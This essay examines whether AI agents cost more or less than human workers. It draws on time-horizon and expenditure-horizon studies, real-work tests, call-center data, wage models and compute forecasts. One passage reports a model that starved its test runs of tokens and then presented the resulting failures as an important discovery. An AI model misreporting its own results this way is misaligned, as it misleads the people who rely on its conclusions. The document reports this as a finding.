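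Using another AI to check the work would reduce *c*, but only if that AI can find the mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render from GPT-5.5. To detect it, a judge had to open the project and inspect the geometry. An AI that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. OpenAI found a smaller problem with its automated grader for GDPval, a test of professional work. The grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

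### Were agents getting more expensive per hour?

METR's best-known measure of AI agents is the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the agent. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but they don't measure the cost of running the agent.

In December 2025, Ord tried to supply the missing costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defined an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by that length. An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour. If horizons and the cost per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same, and agents remain as competitive with people. If the cost per task grows faster than the horizon, agents become less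 competitive on the longest tasks they can do.

To find each model's best performance, METR lets it keep working until the results stop improving, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. METR's total spending is therefore a poor measure of what that performance costs, so Ord used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent running it.

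Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. For each model, Ord found the line of lowest hourly cost that touches its curve, and he called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can do. Beyond it, each hour of work gets more expensive.

At their most cost-effective, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. The models became much more expensive as they approached the limits of their abilities. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour where its performance finally levelled off, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete in half of its attempts.

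These figures are for attempts, so we have to divide by the success rate to get the cost of a result. At 50%, leaving out checking:

| Agent and task | Hourly cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $20 | $90 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $480 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $1,050 | $180 |

GPT-5 cost less than a quarter as much as the engineer on the shorter task, but twice as much on the longer one. The longer task was 2.7 times as long, but running GPT-5 on it cost about 25 times as much.

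Ord also marked the point where a 10% increase in spending lengthened a model's time horizon by only 1%, a tenth of the return at the sweet spot. At both points, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some were approaching human wages. If so, part of the growth in time horizons came from spending that could not continue, and practical use of agents would fall further behind what they could do in METR's tests.

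Ord's data were thin for such a large conclusion, and he listed most of the problems himself. The chart covered a small selection of models. Some did not answer until the last available moment, which made their curves jump at the end. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an earlier one, o1, and Ord suspected that the true prices were several times lower. This matters because o3, one of these models, has both the highest sweet spot and the most striking figure, $350.

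He also compared hourly costs with time horizons but had not yet plotted them against release dates. Sonnet 3.5 and Grok 4 came out about a year apart and had the same lowest hourly cost, so any rise over time was uneven. He had stronger evidence that each model became much more expensive per hour near the limit of its ability.

### The same ability gets cheaper

Ord examined the longest tasks that the newest models could do. Studies of how the price of a fixed level of ability changes are far more favorable to machines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Its abstract also notes, as Ord did, that much of the progress on advanced tests has been possible only with more expensive models.

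Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an estimate of an even faster decline, which Luke Emberson and David Roodman made for Epoch AI in September 2026. They estimated that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. They used five tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each date, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score, counting both the price of a token and the number of tokens each model used, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

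In January 2025, o3 reached a particular score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The price of computing fell more slowly, by a factor of about 1.5 per year between 1940 and 2001, as did the price of DNA sequencing, by a factor of 1.8 per year between 2001 and 2025.

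The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a new level, at about 66% per quarter, and slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Even the slower rate would cut the cost almost fivefold in a year. The early decline may be steeper because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman did not test this.

They caution that companies may train models specifically for well-known tests, that a good test score is not the same as useful work, and that real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. Most of these tests are also short, self-contained problems, whereas Ord examined tasks that take people an hour or more.

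Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example with harder problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell less than the token count did, by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year.

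These findings are compatible with Ord's. The newest ability can be very expensive at first and become cheap soon afterward, and he allowed that customers might only have to wait. At $1,050 per success, o3 cost 5.8 times as much as the engineer on its longest tasks. If that price fell fivefold per year, it would match the engineer's in 13 months, and if it fell 13-fold per year, in about eight. The cost of human checking doesn't fall as fast, so once running costs have fallen far enough, checking accounts for almost all the cost of an accepted result.

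Some results also suggest that the best models need not cost more with each release. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. This second comparison is less even, because OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting and GPT-6.2 Astra at "xhigh", and Fable 5.2's score covered 113 tasks to Astra's 122. But even if the true cost gap were five times smaller, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost a quarter as much per task as another leading model in the same month.

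### How large a budget can an agent use well?

A time horizon counts each task as a success or a failure and does not fix a budget. In July 2026, METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where performance can improve by degrees. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

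The measure depends on agents running out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may pick the apples there faster than a person, but sending it back to the same tree brings in little more. So a company can't run a successful $1,000 agent ten times and expect ten times the improvement.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It estimated that all the work on the contest up to April 2026 had taken 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

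METR ran six AI models as autonomous agents, starting from the 78th record, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the model's tokens and the rental of 32 H100 chips for experiments. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked, and the software running them prompted them to continue if they tried to stop early. Because training times vary by chance, METR then ran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times.

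Many of the apparent gains disappeared in these checks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had produced no real speedup, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. People working at METR's estimated rate would have achieved a 4% speedup for $10,000.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the program that loads the training data, which the agent had found by measuring where the time went. But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and rejected some changes as too brittle, such as one by Opus 4.8 that stopped training as soon as the program first reached the target. METR estimates that he would accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. If Opus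 4.8 spent its full $10,000, its accepted speedup cost about $11,000 per 1%, more than four times the human price.

That calculation includes spending on the agent long after it has used up its best ideas. If an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because a person would charge that much for the same 1%. But a sensible buyer would stop the agent at $500, saving $2,000, and pay a person to find the next improvement. METR calls that $2,000 the cost saving. It is closer to what the agent is worth, but METR finds it harder to estimate.

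The horizons also depend heavily on what human progress costs, which METR knows only roughly:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort. One of the two contributors it interviewed reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, which he did not assign to any particular record. Spread over his 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors had reported for the six records METR asked about. The same person needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the program and the rules. At $150 an hour, that record would cost more than $10,000. METR's straight line for human progress therefore describes an experienced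 contributor. A company with $3,000 to spend and nobody who knows the program would probably do better with the agent.

Other features of the study probably made the agents look worse. METR gave them constant access to all 32 chips, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so using the chips more carefully would have saved money, though METR doubts it would have raised the final speedup. The starting program also already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer for these agents to find. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on this contest, which would give those models an advantage.

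The study measured agents working alone on one problem where a computer can score every attempt. A person using an agent might do better than a person or an agent alone, but METR did not test that.

The results are also out of date. The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, any version of Claude Fable or any Gemini 4 model. The two oldest models it tested found nothing and the two newest did best, so these later models probably have longer horizons. We can't tell how much longer, or whether any of them would beat people at every budget. If one did, the two curves would never cross, and the expenditure horizon would have no finite value.

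### Tests on real work

An employee's work usually has no automatic score. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

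The mistakes often took a lot of work to find. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models, and a reader who looked only at the conclusions could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 made a more obvious mistake by putting so much information in a chart that it was hard to read.

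Epoch repeated the test in November on six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The tasks came from one organization, and its staff decided what counted as good enough. But the staff had a practical reason to want the models to succeed, and they use them when they can. Hong and colleagues removed the simplest chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that step.

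If the success rate is zero, the formula for an accepted result gives no finite cost, and paying for more attempts is pointless. The agent may still save money if a person can repair its work. The cost is then *r* + *c* + *f*, where *f* is the cost of the repairs. A report that takes a person four hours at $150 an hour costs $600. If the agent costs $20, checking takes an hour and repairs take an hour and a half, the total is $395. If the repairs take three hours, the total is $620, which is more than the person would have cost alone. We can't tell from a score of 65% which of these totals is closer, because the missing 35% may be the hardest part of the job. METR notes that some of GDPval's measures include the time and cost of expert review and rework.

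### When the computing bill exceeds the payroll

Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* collects this and several similar reports. Uber's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget early by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and some heavy users had monthly bills of more than $150,000.

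The article's headline says that these companies are paying more for agents than human workers would cost. That doesn't follow from the size of the bills, because a bill depends on how much work the agents do as well as on the price of each result. Consider a software team whose pay comes to $250,000 a month and who used to finish 20 features in that time, at $12,500 each. The team then starts spending $500,000 a month on agents, twice its payroll:

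| Features finished per month | Total monthly cost | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 20, without agents | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 40, with agents | $750,000 | $18,750 |
| 60, with agents | $750,000 | $12,500 |
| 100, with agents | $750,000 | $7,500 |

The bill is the same in the last three rows, but the agents raise the cost per feature in one and lower it in another. We would need to know how much the team produced and whether the extra features were worth having.

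Falling prices can increase total spending. If the cost of a result falls to a fifth of what it was and a company orders ten times as many, it spends twice as much. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported both the rapid decline in AI prices and OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding.

Some of these bills cover more than replacing labor. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its computing costs may include training and testing models, which it would need to do even if people wrote all the code. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but much of that must go to training models and serving customers.

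High spending doesn't prove good value either. Landymore describes workers who compete to use the most tokens, and Meta now bases part of its employees' performance reviews on how much AI they use. These employees have a reason to run an agent whether or not the result is worth the money. Companies can also pay for a better model than the job needs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A company that uses it for those tasks could save money by switching to a cheaper model, without giving any of the work back to people.

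## When does cost decide who gets the work?

An agent that does a job for less than a person charges won't always take that person's work or lower their pay. The effect depends on whether the agent does all of the person's work or only part, and on whether there is enough computing power for everything machines could usefully do.

### Wages when machines are cheap

Economists call a machine and a person substitutes when an employer can use either for the same work. The employer then chooses whichever costs less per acceptable result, so the machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage. If an agent does an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $10, including the cost of checking it, employers have no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $10 an hour for the same work.

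A machine and a person are complements when each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a customer will pay up to $1,000 for a building survey, which needs both computing and a visit from an inspector. If the computing costs $600, at most $400 is left for the inspector. If it falls to $100, the customer could pay the inspector up to $900. Inspectors will get much of the saving only if they are scarce, since otherwise they will compete with one another and customers will keep most of it.

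It can be hard to tell which case applies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from 2014 to 2024 to study how easily four AI companies could replace researchers with computing power. Their baseline model indicated that the two were substitutes. When they accounted for realistic experiments needing more computing as the leading models grew, the same data indicated that the two were complements. If they are complements, a million AI researchers would achieve little without more chips for their experiments.

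People may also keep work that machines do better, if there are too few machines to do everything. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Imagine an economy with 100 machines and 100 people. In an hour, a machine can solve 10 design problems or answer 20 letters, and a person can solve 1 problem or answer 10 letters. The machine is better at both. But a machine gives up half a problem for each letter it answers, and a person gives up only a tenth of one. If 1,000 letters arrive every hour, the economy does best by leaving them to people:

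| Who answers the letters | Letters answered per hour | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1,000 | 1,000, all by machines |
| 50 machines | 1,000 | 600 (500 by the other machines, 100 by people) |

If each solution is worth $30, an hour of machine time is worth $300, and each letter the machine answers costs $15 in lost solutions. A person who answers ten letters an hour saves $150 of machine time, so an employer could pay them up to $150 an hour, even if the machine uses only a few cents' worth of electricity.

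Now suppose factories build so many machines that one rents for $20 an hour. Answering a letter by machine then costs $1, so the most anyone would pay a person to do it is $10 an hour. People still have a comparative advantage in answering letters, but if they need $15 an hour to live on, the work no longer supports them.

### Hanson's model of growth

Around 2001, the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, combined substitutes and complements in one model. He wanted to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. In the simplest version, the economy's output is

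*Y* = *A* × *L*^*α* × *K*^*β* × *M*^*γ*.

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents describe how much each input contributes. Because the formula multiplies the inputs together, adding computers makes each hour of labor more valuable. Intelligent machines instead count as extra labor, so *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is people and *U* is machines that can do people's jobs.

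At first, a machine worker costs more than its work is worth, so nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. Computer prices keep falling until machine workers pay for themselves. Investors then build more of them whenever the wage exceeds the cost of a machine worker, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

Before that point, the annual growth rate of output is

(*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*),

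where *a* is the growth rate of technology, *h* is the growth rate of population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. Afterward, labor's share *α* moves to computers, so *α* becomes zero and *γ* rises by the same amount. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: *α* = 0.25, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.02, technology growing at 1% a year, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. Growth then jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, and world output doubles every 18 months.

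Nearly all of this jump depends on computers getting cheaper. If their prices halved only every five years, the same formula would give 21% growth with machine workers. If prices stayed constant, it would give 4.3%, and wages would stop falling.

In a more gradual version, computers take over one type of job after another. In Hanson's example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. Computers then go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in about four years. Output per person grows 22% a year and more than doubles in that time, but human labor's share of it falls to a third of what it was, so wages fall by about a quarter.

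Hanson assumes that factories can produce machine workers immediately and in any number, and that nobody creates new kinds of jobs. Neither assumption is realistic, and the first makes the change look faster than it could be. He also considers jobs that customers want done only by people, such as serving them in person. If these jobs keep a 5% share of output, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise with it. People could also get richer even as wages fall, if they own enough of the machines.

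Hanson cited an extrapolation of past growth that put the change at around 2025, with large uncertainty. World output is still growing by only a few percent a year. This counts against the extrapolation more than against the model, which includes no date for when machine workers become affordable.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from a world in which AGI already exists. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, mainly assumes that machines can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation and that the total computation available grows without limit.

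He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become extremely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. The economy can keep growing without expanding supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance.

In the long run, machines do all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Restrepo explains why this is consistent with comparative advantage. If only people grew food, its supply would stay the same while expanding computation multiplied the supply of everything else. Food would become so valuable that it would be worth using machines to grow it. Comparative advantage does not require both trading partners to specialize, and a partner with vastly greater resources may produce both goods. So supplementary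 work is the only kind that comparative advantage can leave entirely to people.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect the paper to an old argument about whether a superintelligence would bother to trade with people, or whether we would be like ants to it. Restrepo's answer is that people would still have something to sell, because using a machine for one task always means giving up another. The wage for any kind of work can't exceed

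price of computation × computation needed to replace the worker.

People in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn less than this ceiling, because automating the job would be cheaper than paying a higher wage.

The ceiling gives the efficiency of machines a surprising role, because an inefficient machine leaves room for a higher wage. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Cannell's figures put the rent for a chip of this kind at about $2.28 an hour. At that price, the ceiling is:

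| Computation needed to replace a worker | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $2.28 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $23 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $228 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $2,280 |

Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computation for a different purpose, to compare the computing power of the world's population with that of its computers. He cites 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain, mostly above the range Carlsmith considered most likely, and extends his own range down to 10¹⁵ when calculating labor's share of income. He puts the world's computers at 10²¹ FLOP/s, a 2023 figure that is now too low. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, eight billion people would provide 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, 8,000 times his figure for computers.

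Labor's share of income shrinks as computers multiply. For people to supply only 1% of the combined computing power of brains and machines, computing would have to grow about 800,000-fold from Restrepo's starting point, or 800 million-fold if a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With capacity doubling every year, that would take about 20 years in the first case and 30 in the second. A thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore changes the date by only a decade, and it doesn't affect the final result because Restrepo assumes that computation will keep growing.

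However, these estimates are a weak guide to wages, because an AI system may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job. Pocket calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, though they ran at far below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Wages level off in Restrepo's model but keep falling in Hanson's. In Hanson's model, the number of machine workers grows faster than output, so each new one contributes less. In Restrepo's, once machines can do all bottleneck work, each extra unit of computation adds the same amount to output. Computation therefore keeps its value, and so does human labor, because it saves computation.

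Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, he reasons, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and be better off. Some people's wages could still fall. The argument assumes that computation and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to outbid data centers for land and electricity, its workers might not be able to produce as much as before.

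How wages change as automation spreads depends on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, machines take over the least demanding tasks first, and workers have time to move to others. If computing power is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task, a new method can suddenly replace the people who do it and cut their pay.

Two other papers dispute the assumption that machines can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work. If machines can't do some essential physical task at all, people keep it however much computation there is. If machines can do it but need enormous amounts of computation, people keep it only while computation is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth is the cost of human checking, since unchecked machine work can look valuable while doing damage. Growth would then still depend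 on people's work, but only if machines can't learn to check reliably themselves. If they can, the wage for checking has a ceiling, as it does for other jobs machines can do.

### Shortages of chips and electricity

As Cannell noted, demand for machine workers would push up the price of chips, which would raise the ceiling on wages. In the letter-writing example, if machine rent rose from $20 to $60 an hour, the highest possible wage would rise from $10 to $30.

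AI was already straining supplies of memory chips and electricity in 2026. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of available memory-chip capacity. Because phones also need memory, IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% that year, according to Android Authority. The International Energy Agency reported in November that delays in connecting data centers to the grid were limiting their growth, and that projects planned in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what local grids could support.

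Such shortages protect wages only if they raise the price of computing faster than better models reduce the computation each task needs. If the price doubles but a new model needs only a fifth as much computation for a task, the ceiling on wages falls to 40% of its earlier level. Shortages also tend to be temporary, since high prices encourage companies to build factories and power stations, though building them can take years.

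### Call centers

Call centers are a good place to look for displacement because the work is repetitive, employers can measure it, and much of it is conversation. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that global call-center employment has fallen for eight quarters in a row, the first decline in a decade. Revelio put employment in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

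The decline began in high-income countries, as we would expect if employers choose the cheaper option, because a machine becomes cheaper than a high-wage worker before it becomes cheaper than a low-wage one. An AI service that costs $8 for an hour's worth of calls could replace an American who earns $18 an hour but not a worker abroad who costs $5. Companies moving jobs abroad could produce the same pattern, but that alone wouldn't explain a fall in the worldwide total.

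Two other counts differ from Revelio's. An industry association's count, cited in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026), found that contact centers and related business services in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 4% more than a year earlier. The consultancy Site Selection Group found contact-center jobs roughly flat in the United States and still growing in India, the Philippines, Africa and Latin America, as destinationCRM's *Location Becomes Less Important in Outsourcing Decisions* reports. Both organizations have an interest in a healthy outsourcing industry, but they may also be counting different jobs from Revelio.

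In *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, the economist JC Punongbayan points out that the growing total doesn't rule out displacement, since hiring might have been stronger without AI. He cites research in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. At that rate, a call center needs 13% fewer people to resolve the same number of problems, so employment grows only if the number of problems rises by more than 15%.

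AI might increase the amount of work done in the Philippines by making it easier for companies to employ workers abroad. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that something similar may now be happening to labor. If so, AI complements Filipino workers and helps them replace more expensive workers elsewhere.

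Quality also slows the shift to AI. ETV Bharat cites a survey in which 82% of consumers preferred human support, and a report from the AI company Cresta in which AI resolved only 9% of support conversations by itself. Another 76% involved both AI and people, so companies are still paying for both in most conversations.

### When cheap attempts aren't enough

Extra attempts at a task help only if some of them might be good enough and somebody can recognize which. A hundred mediocre translations of a poem are worth less than one good one. In mathematics, a successful attempt is unusually easy to recognize, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

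If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But if the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, the chance may be close to zero every time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested this with 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

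A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none in 272 attempts, with a combined budget of more than $80,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three more at least once, including a question about sums that Erdős posed in 1931. But all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The chance of success evidently varied enormously between problems, so repeating an attempt was worthwhile for only a few of them.

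This also makes the cost of a solution hard to state. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. With failures included, the original test cost roughly $10,000 per solution, about a month's pay for a mathematician on $120,000 a year. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, or more than $44,000 each. These are modest prices for important results, but we can't multiply them to estimate what solving the remaining 63 would cost.

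Other published costs omit even more. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten long-standing problems and put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at about $2,000 in total. That figure excludes writing up the results and translating them into Lean. The programmer Simon Willison, who took the figure to be per problem, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

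Google DeepMind disclosed that its AlphaProof Nexus system solved 9 of 353 statements of Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. If it spent $300 on every problem, including those it failed to solve, each solution cost about $12,000. The researchers later found that a much simpler agent could solve the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. So more spending could make up for a worse design, at least on problems that a better system had already solved.

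By December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved within six months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Anthropic has not published the cost, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that Alpöge's access to a company's computers was essential.

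Comparing that cost with a mathematician's salary would make little sense, since people had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859 and nobody could have hired someone to do it. Mathematicians are now examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so AI may not have been necessary. But before either proof existed, a buyer could not have gotten one more cheaply elsewhere.

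A buyer may also want more than a correct answer. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Someone who wanted to understand turbulence better would still need people, or a better machine, to explain the proof.

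### Paying to be first

OpenAI announced that result while human mathematicians, including Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, were nearing their own solution. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had become a "scrappy, messy battle". Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger solution in November. The prize money is tiny compared with what these companies spend on computing, so they presumably competed for other reasons, such as showing what their models could do.

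A company racing its competitors may sensibly choose the more expensive worker. Suppose a research team could develop a new model in nine months for $15 million, and AI agents could develop the same model in six months for $150 million. If reaching customers three months earlier brings in an extra $300 million, the company should use the agents, even though they cost ten times as much. Governments can reason similarly about weapons or codebreaking. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography. An intelligence agency that expected a rival to find such a weakness first might pay many times that, even if a human codebreaker would charge less.

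## Does the comparison with the brain help to forecast AI?

If computing power limits what AI can do, we can try to predict when machines will match people by estimating how much the brain computes and when that much computing will be affordable. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) made an early forecast of this kind and arrived at the 2020s.

### Moravec's forecast

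Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times per second. A program needed about 100 instructions per point each time, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith's later range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s includes this figure.

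Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so an estimate ten times higher would have fitted the result just as well if Kasparov applied one three-hundredth.

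He expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power to imitate a person within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use them for that, because human labor was cheap and a $20 million machine had better uses. He therefore extrapolated the price of computing to estimate when about $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and got the 2020s.

He was nearly right about processors. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched at $999 in 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second at 32-bit precision and more at lower precision. But he was wrong about memory. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than the 100 terabytes he estimated a brain's equivalent would need.

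The AI systems that do skilled work in 2026 also run on far more expensive machines, which many customers share. Moravec suggested that a factory could train a program on a computer 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's and then copy the result into every robot, but his forecast does not estimate how much training the program would need. Open Philanthropy explained, when it published Carlsmith's work, that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. A forecast that includes how much training is needed therefore accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software, which Moravec's forecast left out.

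### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. TAI here means a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She multiplies this by ten because engineers usually do worse than evolution, a judgment that drew on comparing artifacts with organs. The model therefore needs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the amount of experience a person takes in during one second. For a language model, a subjective second is three or four words, however quickly it reads them. Based on the networks of 2020, she expects such a model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.

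The cost of training also depends on how many examples the model needs and how long each one lasts:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples.

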